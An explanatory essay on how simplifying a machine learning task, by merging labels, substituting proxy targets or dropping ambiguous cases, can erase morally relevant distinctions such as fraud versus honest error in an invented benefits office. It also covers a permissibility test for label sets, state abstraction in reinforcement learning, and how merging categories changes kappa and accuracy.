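# How simplifying a machine learning task can remove a morally relevant distinction

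## What it means to simplify a machine learning task

Supervised machine learning is a way of building software that sorts cases or predicts outcomes by generalising from examples that people have already labelled with answers. Lenders use it to rank applicants, hospitals to pick out patients for extra care, and public offices to decide which files a caseworker should open first. Before training such a system, someone has to turn a goal in ordinary words, such as "find the claims that need attention", into a task a computer can carry out, with a fixed list of possible answers, a set of examples and a way to score the system's answers.

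People who define a machine learning task nearly always simplify it. They use fewer categories than the world contains, predict something they have data on instead of the thing they care about, or leave out cases that people can't agree on. Most of these simplifications lose nothing important. A few remove a distinction that determines what an institution may do to a person, such as whether someone claiming benefits lied or misread the form.

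### From requirement to action

Consider an invented benefits office with 10,000 files. Policy lays down what should happen in each kind of case.

| What happened | Files | What the office must do |
|---|---|---|
| Payment correct | 8,200 | Nothing |
| Overpaid through an honest mistake | 1,600 | Correct the payment, without penalty |
| Overpaid through fraud | 200 | Penalise the claimant |

The right-hand column states the requirement, which is what the system must achieve in the world, as set by law, policy or the people it serves. The office and its figures are invented, but the distinction between the last two rows is real. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) separates fraud from claimant error by whether it suspects fraudulent intent, as the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025 26* (2026) explains.

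To automate part of this work, the office first needs a target, the outcome the model will predict, and a label set, the list of categories it can assign. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) takes these definitions from the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who add that the labels must be mutually exclusive. The choice is easy for spam filtering because people roughly agree on which messages are spam. An employer who wants software to find "good" employees has to invent the category, and might define it as people who are rarely late. The benefits office can use its three rows as an obvious label set: correct, mistake, and fraud.

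The labelled examples come next. Caseworkers read each file and judge which one label to give it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats every human label as a measurement, shaped partly by the property of interest and partly by the labeller's thinking, setting and social surroundings. A "fraud" label in the office's data means that a caseworker concluded from the evidence in the file that the claimant meant to deceive. The amount of evidence needed depends on the purpose. According to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), a suspicion of intent is enough for DWP's published estimates, while a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt.

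Training then searches for a model that reproduces the labels. Write xᵢ for the recorded facts of file i (income, household, dates) and yᵢ for its label. A model h takes the facts and returns a label, and a loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad each wrong answer is. The training objective, which *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) gives in its standard form for two labels, is to make the average loss over all N examples as small as possible:

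L(h) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In the simplest version, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so L(h) is the share of files the model gets wrong. The requirement can influence training only through the terms of this formula. With the simple loss, calling an honest person a fraudster adds as much to L(h) as calling a fraudster honest. And if no label yᵢ is "fraud", training will not produce a model that returns "fraud".

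The team holds back some of the labelled files and runs the finished model on them. The model's accuracy is the share of its answers that match the caseworkers'. (A model that classified all 10,000 files as correct would be 82% accurate.) Accuracy measures agreement with the labels, so if the team trains and tests the model on the wrong labels, the score will not show the mistake.

Finally, someone assigns an action to each output: no letter, a letter correcting the payment, or a penalty notice. This is the only step the claimant notices, and the one the requirement is about.

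### Three ways to make the task easier

Two hundred fraud files are not many to learn from, and caseworkers disagree more about intent than about sums. So the team may merge the fine-grained labels "mistake" and "fraud" into a single coarse label, "overpaid", with 1,800 files. Mistake and fraud remain subclasses of "overpaid", even if nobody keeps track of them.

Suppose the resulting model separates the 1,800 overpaid files from the 8,200 correct ones without error. The office now has a list of 1,800 people, but the output doesn't distinguish the 200 who committed fraud from the 1,600 who made honest mistakes. Penalising everyone on the list would punish people for honest mistakes, and penalising no one would leave the frauds unpunished. The policy forbids both. A conventional fairness audit, which compares error rates between groups such as men and women, would find no problem, because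 a model with no errors has the same error rate for every group. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) makes the general point: an algorithm can satisfy group fairness criteria and still predict the wrong quantity.

Whether the merge does harm depends on what happens after it. If a caseworker opens each of the 1,800 files and judges intent before anything happens to the claimant, the merge is harmless, because the model only selects files for review and the caseworker still makes the distinction.

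A second shortcut keeps the number of categories the same but changes the target. Intent is hard to establish, but every file has a field showing whether the office has investigated the claimant before. The team can train a model to predict that field, which then serves as a proxy target, a measurable outcome used in place of the one specified in the requirement. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for using proxies. Sometimes nobody can observe the real outcome, as with true criminal behaviour. In other cases people could measure it, but practical barriers stop them, as with a detailed assessment of each patient's health needs. Both reasons apply to fraud, because an interview would settle some files, at some expense, while others would always remain doubtful.

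Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, call the usual result a "target of convenience", one with easily available data. Their example is using arrests to stand in for crime, although many crimes go unseen and police choose whom to arrest for the ones they do see. "Investigated before" has the same defect, because it records a decision by the office, while the requirement concerns the claimant's conduct. Some of the 8,200 correct files will belong to people whom investigators cleared, and some of the 200 frauds will never have attracted attention. A model that predicts the field very well could, in effect, be predicting whom the office tends to suspect.

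Some proxies are better than this, and judging one takes knowledge of the setting. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) give the example of a model meant to find children "at risk". The proxy is whether a child goes into care within six months of a visit from child protective services. They want the project team and the people affected to discuss whether such a proxy is reasonable while the team is formulating the problem, before it collects data.

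The third shortcut is to drop the files that are hard to label, which can improve a model. In *Ambiguous Annotations*, Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) removed highly ambiguous images from the training data of a pedestrian detector for self-driving cars, which improved the detector on three standard measures. They also found that removing images safely requires understanding the dataset and the class in question, because the remaining images must still be representative.

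In the benefits office, whether a payment was too high is mostly arithmetic, so the files that caseworkers cannot label will mostly be ones where intent is in doubt. Setting aside 100 files removes only 1% of the data, but if all 100 are frauds that nobody could establish, it removes half the fraud category. Similar files will keep arriving once the system is in use, and the model will label them anyway. If the team also left such files out of the test data, it will not know how often those labels are right.

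### When a distinction is morally relevant

Discussions of equal treatment usually start from Aristotle's principle that like cases call for like treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) explains that this principle is generally accepted but empty until someone specifies which features make two cases alike. Under the related principle of proportional equality, people who differ in a relevant respect are due correspondingly different treatment. An institution can therefore go wrong by grouping together people who are relevantly different, as well as by separating people who are relevantly the same, which is the familiar complaint about discrimination.

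A morally relevant distinction is a difference between cases that changes what an institution may or must do to the people affected. We can test for one by altering a single fact in a case file, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the permitted treatment changes. Replacing "misread the form" with "lied on the form" changes a penalty from forbidden to required, while replacing "applied online" with "applied by post" leaves the permitted treatment the same.

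Whether it is acceptable to merge two categories can depend on the decision. If the office's finance team only wants to forecast how much the office will overpay next year, it can merge mistake and fraud, because the forecast doesn't affect any claimant. Merging becomes a problem when a single label covers cases that require different treatment and no later step separates them.

The test takes the office's policy as given, so someone might object that a claimant who filled in a form wrongly in the week of a bereavement deserves gentler handling than one who was merely careless. The policy treats these claimants alike, so a model that merges them loses no distinction that the policy makes, and the objection is to the policy itself. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn against confusing an objection to a decision maker's goals with an objection to the target chosen to serve them. The two problems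 also have different remedies. A better label set will not fix a bad policy, but it is needed when the existing labels cannot express a good one.

### What makes a simplification quiet

A simplification happens quietly when nobody records it, or when the people who set the requirement do not know about it. For example, a programmer may note in a code comment that categories were merged, but the head of policy will never read the code. Or everyone at a meeting may agree to the merge without recording it, and three years later they have all left the organization.

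A modeller can remove a morally relevant distinction without bad intent. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) distinguishes the person who builds the model from the person who decides what to do with its output, because the two roles have different aims. The modeller wants predictive performance and usually has little specific knowledge of the field. To such a person, having 200 examples of one kind of overpayment and 1,600 of another looks like a statistical problem, and combining them looks like sensible data preparation. Something similar happens with software that doesn't use machine learning. When a policy is vague, programmers make their own judgement calls. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe this as usurping the authority to define policy, though the programmers may have thought they were just finishing the job.

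There is not always a single moment at which somebody could have objected. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes the framing of a data science problem as repeated translation between strategic goals and tractable problems, whose wording can change throughout the project. Each translation can be sensible given the previous one. The office asks for help with fraud, the team takes this to mean finding "problem claims", the label available in the data is "overpaid", and the finished product goes into service as fraud detection. This is then a case of task substitution, in which a system built for an easier task than the one required is described as performing the original task.

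### Simplification as ordinary practice

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had chosen their targets. Validity, meaning whether the target captures what the modeller intends to measure, was one of five criteria they weighed, along with predictive performance, simplicity, resource requirements, and whether the task definition would work in other places. One of them, who ran a data science team at an education company, gave up a more sophisticated essay-scoring model with several outputs because it made the code less reliable. Another had meant to predict heart disease as a complication of diabetes, found it too hard, and switched to kidney function. That project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the researcher said the new target's weaknesses would have mattered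 more in a clinic.

The people Guerdan and colleagues interviewed made reasonable compromises, but they often tolerated flaws in validity, while several held to fixed cutoffs for predictive performance. One decided whether a project should go ahead using a threshold of 0.7 on AU-ROC, a common measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The researchers suggest that participants were stricter about performance because it fits into a single number, whereas validity takes several kinds of evidence. The statistician John Tukey recommended the opposite priority in 1962, writing "Far better an approximate answer to the right question" (quoted in MacTutor's *Quotations John Tukey*). The fifteen interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the study can't show how common this habit is, but it does show how the habit could do harm. If a model that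 separates fraud from mistake falls short of the cutoff, merging the two categories may be the easiest way to reach it.

Some participants do resist simplifying the task. One had a model that predicted coeliac disease test results with good accuracy, then realized that the only patients tested were those who had already looked ill to a doctor, whereas the clinic wanted to screen everyone. The team found no way to fix this flaw, which the accuracy figure had not revealed, and discontinued the project.

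Other simplifications are disclosed and harmless. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine tests of language understanding, one of which asks whether a second sentence follows from a first. Some of the older datasets used for that test had three answers: the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Wang and colleagues merged the last two into "not entailment" so that all the datasets would match, and they said so in the paper. They also converted a test of working out what a pronoun refers to into a question about pairs of sentences, and warned that scores on the converted version do not correspond systematically to scores on the original. Even so, an early release of a third test could be solved as an easier task than the one they had described, and they had to replace it.

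Simplifying a task is normal and often harmless. Whether merging two labels does harm depends on how the labels are used. In a research benchmark, nobody's treatment depended on the difference between "contradicts" and "neither". But if a platform removes posts that contradict official medical advice and leaves up posts the advice doesn't address, the merged label "not entailment" covers both the posts it must remove and the posts it must leave up.

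## Checking whether a set of labels can support the decision

Before anyone labels a file or trains a model, a team can check whether merging labels would remove a morally relevant distinction. The team needs only a table of what the institution may do in each kind of case.

### Filling in the action table

The team first lists every action that the system's output can trigger, including doing nothing and anything that follows automatically, such as a payment stopping when a claimant doesn't answer a letter. The benefits office has three actions: send no letter, correct the payment, or correct it and impose a penalty.

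The team next lists the kinds of case, as finely as law or policy divides them. At this point it doesn't matter whether the office has data on each kind. The team should work from the rule book, because rows are easy to forget. For SNAP, the main food-aid programme in the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) divides claims for overpaid benefits into intentional violations, unintended household errors, and agency errors. A claims handbook from Colorado (2025) still uses these three types. In Britain, DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* also has a category for overpayments caused by officials. The invented office, by contrast, has no row for its own mistakes.

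It also has no row for people who receive too little. According to the National Audit Office, DWP estimates that claimants' honest errors led to £2.0 billion of overpayments in 2025-26. Claimants missed out on an estimated £3.7 billion in the same year through their own errors, but DWP reports this in a separate publication. A team that copied its label set from the fraud and error statistics would have no category for those claimants and would probably label them "payment correct".

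The example keeps three rows for simplicity. For each row, the team marks which actions the policy permits.

| Kind of case | No letter | Correct the payment | Correct it and penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment correct | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Honest mistake | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Fraud | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |

Finally, the team checks whether each merged category has a column with "permitted" in all of its rows. The category "overpaid" fails this check because it combines the last two rows, which have no such column.

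### The test and its proof

Let q be the function that maps each fine label to its coarse label, so that q(mistake) = q(fraud) = overpaid. Let A(y) be the set of actions permissible for fine label y. A rule that sees only coarse labels must assign one action to each coarse label. Such a rule can act permissibly in every case if and only if, for every coarse label c,

⋂ A(y) ≠ ∅, taking the intersection over all y with q(y) = c.

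In words, every merged category must have at least one action that is permissible for all its members.

To prove the "if" direction, suppose every merged category has a shared action. We can then build a rule that assigns each coarse label one of its category's shared actions. That action is on the permitted list for every kind of case with that label, so the rule never leads to an impermissible action.

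For the "only if" direction, suppose some rule always acts permissibly. Take any merged category and look at the action the rule assigns to it. Every member of the category gets that action, and by assumption it is permissible for each of them, so the category has a shared action. It follows that if even one category lacks a shared action, no rule will do, however clever its author. (The proof assumes that the coarse labels are correct and that every kind of case really occurs.)

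The team has to compare all the rows of a category at once, because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose the office merges three groups of claimants under the label "needs special contact". It may phone or visit blind claimants, and write to or visit deaf ones. It may write to or phone claimants who are hiding from a violent partner, but must never visit them. Any two of these groups share a way of making contact, but no single way works for all three, so the office can't use the merged label to decide how to contact a claimant.

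Choosing at random doesn't avoid this result either. If the office penalised 200 of its 1,800 overpaid claimants by lottery, it would on average punish about 178 honest people and 22 frauds. Splitting a category never turns a pass into a fail, because each smaller category has fewer rows that need to agree.

The test can be too easy to pass. If the policy allowed the office to penalise fraud but did not require it to, "correct the payment" would be permissible for both kinds of overpayment, and the merge would pass with a rule that penalises nobody. If doing nothing is permissible in every row, even a system with only one label passes, because it never does anything forbidden, although it achieves nothing. So the table has to record duties as well as prohibitions, by marking "no letter" as forbidden wherever the office is obliged to act. Where the policy imposes no strict duty, the team needs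 to check separately whether the shared action would serve the system's purpose.

### What the merge costs

Suppose a wrongful penalty counts as a loss of 10 and an unpunished fraud as a loss of 4, and the model identifies overpaid claimants without error. If the office penalises everyone marked "overpaid", it punishes 1,600 honest people out of 1,800, for a loss of 1,600 × 10 = 16,000. If it penalises no one, the loss is 200 × 4 = 800. If the model instead predicted the fine labels without error, the office could penalise exactly the 200 frauds, for a loss of 0.

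Penalising the whole group would be the better of the two coarse policies only if frauds made up more than 10/14 of it, or about 71%. They make up 11%, so the lowest loss the office can achieve with the coarse label is 800. Merging the labels may well raise the accuracy that the team reports, but no improvement in coarse accuracy can reduce this loss, because all of it arises within the 1,800.

The distinction can sometimes be recovered from other information. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example in which two situations, 2a and 2b, are merged into one. The same action leads to different results in each, so the merged description isn't enough to predict the result. But a different earlier move led to each situation, so anyone who remembers that move can tell them apart. The office's files might contain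 similar information, such as a note that the claimant reported the overpayment herself. A later step that uses this note can separate some honest mistakes from the other cases, which is impossible from the model's label alone.

This works only if the recorded facts differ. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied patients who came to an emergency room with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score for these patients uses nine inputs. The researchers sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups whose members had identical inputs. An algorithm that uses only those inputs must give every member of a group the same answer, but doctors can tell members apart because they see the patients. Within the groups, the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge carried some information about who later came to harm. The researchers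 call this result suggestive, and most groups held only a handful of patients. The evidence was firmer when they grouped patients by risk score alone.

A human reviewer can therefore restore a lost distinction if the reviewer sees more than the system does. A caseworker who receives only a list of names marked "overpaid" can't restore it, and neither could a rule. A caseworker who rereads the same file may notice something the model missed, and one who interviews the claimant gets new information. The choice of cases to send to the reviewer also matters. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found that algorithms often beat people on average, but that human judgement improved the predictions in particular cases that the researchers could identify in advance.

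### The same problem in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied merging for decades and have proved results about what information it destroys. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and reward which action to take in each situation, or state. Real problems have too many states to treat separately, so designers use a state abstraction, a function that maps many detailed states to one abstract state. This function merges states in the same way that q merges labels.

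Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, show that a program can ignore a detail if a single action is optimal in all states that differ only in that detail. The permissibility test is the same condition with "permissible" in place of "optimal". Their main example is a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and deliver her. Her destination doesn't affect where the taxi should go until she is in the car, so the program can merge states with different destinations before the pickup but not after it. Similarly, a claimant's intent is irrelevant while the benefits office works out how much it overpaid, but becomes relevant when the office considers a penalty.

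Jong and Stone also warn that passing the condition may not be enough, because a merged description can express the best policy and still prevent a program from learning it. Suppose the office can explain an error in a short letter or a long one, and records the result as "informed" in both cases. Some informed claimants understood the letter and others are still confused, but the office's next step is to close the file either way, so the merge passes. A program that learns from costs which letter to send will pick the short one, because both letters lead to "informed" and the short one is cheaper. But the short letter leaves more people confused, and they will repeat the mistake next year.

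In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) sorted the possible conditions for merging into five types, from strict to lax. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of such a problem. The table follows the restatements in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and in a companion paper by Walsh, Li and Littman, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Its last column concerns Q-learning, a common method that estimates the long-run value of each action from experience.

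| Merge two states only if they share | Does planning with merged states give an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards and the chances of reaching each abstract state, for every action | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action, whatever policy follows | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action, if the best policy follows | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may never settle |
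| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

The permissibility test resembles the last and weakest row. It is good enough for one-off decisions, such as a single penalty notice. When an action changes which cases arrive later, the test is a minimum, and a team would also want merged cases to have similar consequences.

Even the strict conditions assume that later decisions don't depend on the detail the merge removed. Li and colleagues proved that any merge meeting the condition in the first row also meets the one in the second. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the later policy does depend on the removed detail, so two states that looked interchangeable have different values. Something like this could happen in the office if the model ignores a claimant's neighbourhood but the caseworker sees the address in the file and acts on it.

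The theory is less useful for moral questions because it measures every loss in reward. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies approximate merging because exact conditions are of little use where no two situations are exactly alike. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* lists a bound for one version of approximate merging. If merged states never differ by more than ε in the value of any action, the loss is at most 2ε·RMax/(1 − γ)², where RMax is the largest possible reward and γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. Such a bound limits the size of the loss, regardless of who bears it. If the benefits office penalises nobody, it loses 800 units over 10,000 files, or 0.08 a file. That may be a fine result by the standards of approximate abstraction, but it leaves all 200 frauds without the penalty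 that the policy requires.

Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, argue that simplifying a task does the most damage when several actions are about equally good for the task but have very different ethical implications. If the description of the state omits the ethically relevant details, the resulting policy will treat ethically different situations alike. A designer who keeps only the details that affect reward will tend to drop the ethically relevant ones. Their example is a power company whose system can set prices to low, normal or high. If the designer removes "normal", customers will sometimes pay the high price when the normal one would have been best. If the designer groups the city into fewer neighbourhoods, the system may cut people off unnecessarily.

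A system that infers people's values from their behaviour can also misread those values systematically if it lacks a concept the people are using. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) analyses this problem. For example, caseworkers might penalise some overpayments and forgive others of the same size because they judge the claimants' intent differently. A program with no concept of intent might conclude that the caseworkers were inconsistent or lenient.

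Designers of these systems have an excuse for leaving details out. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) analysed problems posed by the main ethical theories and found that most are intractable, meaning that the computing time needed for an exact answer grows impractically fast as the problem gets bigger. Some compromise is then unavoidable. But the excuse is much weaker for a system that only sorts cases. Nashed and colleagues note that each detail added to a state description multiplies the number of states, whereas adding a class to a classifier requires more labelled examples but does not by itself make the problem intractable. Splitting "overpaid" into "mistake" and "fraud" is therefore computationally feasible, though the labels are difficult to get.

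### When nobody can see the distinction

The most serious objection to fine-grained labels is that caseworkers may have to guess at intent from a file of dates and sums. A model trained on those guesses will reproduce them, applying the label "fraud" to people whose files don't show intent. On this view, "overpaid" is the honest label, because the office knows only that these people were paid too much.

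DWP's own statistics lend the objection some support. When a claimant does not supply the evidence reviewers ask for and the claim ends, DWP assumes fraud. It looks at these cases again after four months. Until recently, DWP restored payments to people who returned to Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, without further checks, so it had no grounds for removing the assumed fraud from its figures. It now checks returning claimants and removes the assumed fraud if they provide the evidence. This change reduced the Universal Credit fraud estimate for 2024-25 by £130 million. An assumption that analysts can later revise is defensible in statistics, but a model trained on the earlier labels would have learned, in part, to label people as fraudulent because they had not sent in documents.

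A rise in agreement is no evidence that merging labels was sound, because merging can never lower agreement. Two people who chose the same fine label still agree after the merge, and some who chose different ones now agree too. So if caseworkers agree more often about "overpaid" than about "fraud", that doesn't justify using the coarser label. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a protocol for labelling the steps that AI agents take when they use software tools, shows with a short inequality that merging can't lower agreement. In that study, agreement was 0.982 with 24 labels, 0.986 after merging some of them, and also 0.986 with a single label for everything.

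The strong version still holds, and we can calculate from the office's own costs how accurate a model using fine labels would need to be. Suppose a model catches a share t of the frauds and wrongly flags a share f of the honest mistakes. The cost is 16,000f + 800(1 − t), which is lower than the cost of penalising nobody only if f is less than t/20. A model that catches half the frauds must therefore flag fewer than 40 of the 1,600 honest claimants, which guesswork won't achieve. Even a model that met this standard would wrongly punish some people, which the policy forbids. It would also fail the permissibility test, because if the model sometimes labels honest claimants "fraud", that output covers two kinds of case, just like a merged category, and no penalty is permissible for both.

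Read strictly, that would rule out every fallible system, including human courts. Real institutions avoid the problem by making the permissible action depend on what they have established as well as on what happened. APHSA's *Fraud Prevention Response Efforts in SNAP*, from an association of American human-services agencies, explains that fraud must be formally established through an administrative or criminal process before an agency can impose penalties. The action table should therefore have separate rows for "fraud established" and "intent undetermined." The office can't observe intent, but it can observe whether it has completed a process that settles the question. *Canonical Procedural Actions* recommends the same approach for labels in general, with definitions that name observable distinctions and an option to abstain where the evidence supports none.

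The objection is a good reason not to train a model to guess intent, but it doesn't justify merging the categories and continuing to penalise claimants. The team still has to do something about the 1,800 overpaid claimants, and it has three reasonable options.

The team can keep the coarse label and attach a neutral action, such as asking the claimant to explain the discrepancy. This adds a column to the table with "permitted" in both overpaid rows, so the merge passes. France's family benefits agency, for example, uses a risk score to choose whose files to check. If the enquiry always settled intent, it would produce a lower total loss than penalising nobody as long as each enquiry added less than 800/1,800, or about 0.44 units, counting the time and worry it caused both the claimant and the office. If it caught only half the frauds and never punished an honest person, the limit would be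 0.22. The action must also stay neutral throughout. DWP's practice of assuming fraud when evidence doesn't arrive shows how a request for documents can become an accusation without anyone deciding to make one, so the team must decide in advance what happens to people who don't reply.

Gathering more evidence is better when the office can obtain the missing information and will need it often. Caseworkers could interview a sample of claimants and base the training labels on what they learn, while still allowing "undetermined" as an answer. If the office could establish fraud in 100 of the 200 cases and left the other 100 unpunished, the total loss would fall from 800 to 400 units, with nobody wrongly penalised. The evidence would be worth up to 400 units. However, gathering it could also mean collecting facts about claimants that the office should not have, which this calculation leaves out.

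The last option is to keep the penalty decision out of the system. This suits cases where more evidence is out of reach and the neutral action would defeat the purpose, for instance because the office has nobody to read 1,800 explanations. A computer can still do the arithmetic and correct the payments. For the benefits office, the neutral enquiry seems the best starting point, since it passes the test immediately and leaves intent to a process that can examine it. The case for it would be weaker if most enquiries produced no answer, because the office would then have investigated 1,600 honest people for little gain.

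### Who decides which distinctions count

So far the policy has been clear about which differences matter, but people often disagree about that, even when they agree on every fact of the case. For example, DWP counts some overpayments as claimant error when the claimant failed to declare income from another benefit. Since 2018-19 the head of the National Audit Office, which audits DWP, has maintained that these overpayments are official error, because DWP already had the information in its own records. Failure to take account of income from other benefits led to an estimated £62 million of overpayments in 2025-26 across the benefits that DWP measured.

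A team building a label set from DWP's data would adopt DWP's side of this argument, probably without knowing that there was one. The team can avoid taking a side by splitting the category and giving "undeclared income that the department already had on record" its own label. Merging labels can then reproduce either party's classification, and nobody has to reopen the files if the auditor ever prevails. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a method for mapping the choices that AI agents make when they analyse data, uses the rule "When uncertain, split", because an analyst can always merge two groups later, while a mistaken merge makes it look as though people agreed when they did not.

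Splitting a label keeps different actions possible, but someone still has to decide which actions are permitted for the new row. For a public benefit, the legislature and the officials who answer to it should decide, even if only the modeller knows there is a choice to make. Nashed and colleagues observe that designers of decision-making models often choose what to include by instinct and seldom write down their reasons, so outsiders have nothing to examine. An action table is easier to contest because a welfare adviser with no technical training can read it and object that a row is missing or that the office has marked the wrong action as permitted.

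While people still disagree, the team can fill in the table once for each view and run the test on both. Suppose one side thinks that undeclared income already on record is the claimant's fault and the other thinks it is the department's. If both would correct the payment without a penalty, the dispute makes no difference to this system, and the team can go ahead with that action. If one side would recover the money and the other would write it off, someone with authority over the policy has to choose before the team trains a model.

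## Merging classes and what it does to reported accuracy

Teams often merge classes for practical reasons, such as a shortage of examples, without asking what the institution will do with the result. The invented benefits office has only 200 fraud files. If its team holds back 40 of them for testing, 160 are left for training, and a single test file changes the measured detection rate for fraud by 2.5 percentage points. Some datasets have far smaller classes. Central European University's *When Your “Ready to Use” Dataset Has the Same Category Listed Twice* (2026) describes a collection of complaints to the American consumer finance regulator, with 64,000 training examples, which the university uses in a course. Seven categories had fewer than five examples each, so the teachers dropped them, which removed sixteen complaints. That does no harm in a course, but in a benefits office a category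 with four files might be the one for payments that officials got wrong.

Fine-grained labels also take more work to assign. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators read political tweets and decided whether the writer had left a premise unstated, a conclusion unstated, or neither. They had to reconstruct the argument in each tweet, and they reported that the quality of their work dropped after about two hours a day. Labels in old records can also be inconsistent, because an institution may have renamed its categories or applied them differently over the years.

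*Information-theoretic Classification Accuracy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that practitioners commonly combine ambiguous labels in an ad hoc way to improve accuracy. Combining labels raises reported accuracy even when the model stays the same.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

Teams often justify merging classes by pointing out that annotators disagree. Suppose two caseworkers label the same 100 files. The rows of this table are the first caseworker's labels, and the columns are the second's.

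| | Correct | Mistake | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistake | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Fraud | 1 | 10 | 9 |

They agree on 45 + 16 + 9 = 70 files, but they would agree on some files by luck. Each of them labels 50% of the files "correct", 30% "mistake" and 20% "fraud". If they handed out those labels at random, they would agree on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the files. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

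κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ) = (0.70 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Merging "mistake" and "fraud" into "overpaid" raises kappa to 0.80, because the caseworkers now agree on 90 files and chance agreement is 50%. The increase comes from the 20 files that one caseworker called a mistake and the other called fraud, which now count as agreement. Among the 45 files that both caseworkers consider overpaid, they agree about intent in 25, which gives a kappa of 0.09. Their agreement about intent is therefore barely better than chance, and readers given only the 0.80 would not know this.

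Merging doesn't always raise kappa. Raw agreement can't fall, but chance agreement rises as well, sometimes by more. If the office merged "correct" with "mistake" instead, raw agreement would rise to 78% and chance agreement to 68%, so kappa would drop to 0.31. The exact condition appears in Warrens (2010), *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*. Merging categories i and j raises kappa exactly when

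(pᵢⱼ + pⱼᵢ)/(pᵢ₊p₊ⱼ + pⱼ₊p₊ᵢ) > (1 − pₒ)/(1 − pₑ).

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of files that the first annotator puts in category i and the second in category j, while pᵢ₊ and p₊ᵢ are the shares that the first and second annotators put in i overall. The left side compares how often annotators mix up this pair with how often they would by chance, and the right side makes the same comparison for all the categories together. The right side is 0.48. The left side is well above that for "mistake" and "fraud", at 1.67, and below it for "correct" and "mistake", at 0.27.

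Warrens also proves that practically every table with three or more categories contains one pair whose merger raises kappa and another whose merger lowers it. A team that wants a higher kappa can therefore almost always get one by choosing which categories to merge. In a well-known table of the occupations of 3,500 British fathers and sons, successive mergers raise kappa from 0.18 with five categories to 0.41 with two. Warrens cautions against using statistics alone to improve a set of categories, because the new categories may be more reliable but make less sense.

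The tweet study shows both effects. Merging the two kinds of unstated content raised agreement in the main dataset from 0.453 to 0.516 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows more than two annotators. In the first small training set, merging lowered agreement from 0.100 to 0.018.

Low agreement may also have causes that merging classes does not fix. The tweet annotators used the same labels and guidelines for every batch, yet alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75, and the researchers attribute most of this variation to who annotated each batch. While they were still writing the guidelines, agreement on the three labels had risen from 0.10 to 0.41 over three rounds as the instructions became stricter. Agreement also depends on where the labels come from. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), labels drawn from two sections of the same radiology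 report had an average kappa of only 0.31, although one radiologist had written both sections.

More detailed annotation can even help people agree. Experts who judged long answers to medical questions for *CQA-Eval* (2025) reached agreement of 0.90 or 0.88 on correctness when they annotated in fine detail, compared with 0.74 on a coarse three-point scale. Agreement on the other two qualities they judged did not reliably improve. Still, a team with a low kappa should try improving its instructions and rechecking its sources before it drops a distinction that someone's treatment depends on.

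### How the accuracy figure changes

Suppose the office's team trains a model on all three labels and tests it on 10,000 files with the usual mix. A confusion table shows the results, with rows for what really happened and columns for the model's answers.

| | Model: correct | Model: mistake | Model: fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment correct | 8,000 | 200 | 0 | 8,200 |
| Honest mistake | 100 | 1,100 | 400 | 1,600 |
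| Fraud | 20 | 100 | 80 | 200 |

The model gets 8,000 + 1,100 + 80 = 9,180 files right, so its accuracy is 91.8%. Its recall on fraud, meaning the share of frauds it labels as fraud, is 80/200 = 40%. It also labels 480 people as frauds, 400 of whom made honest mistakes.

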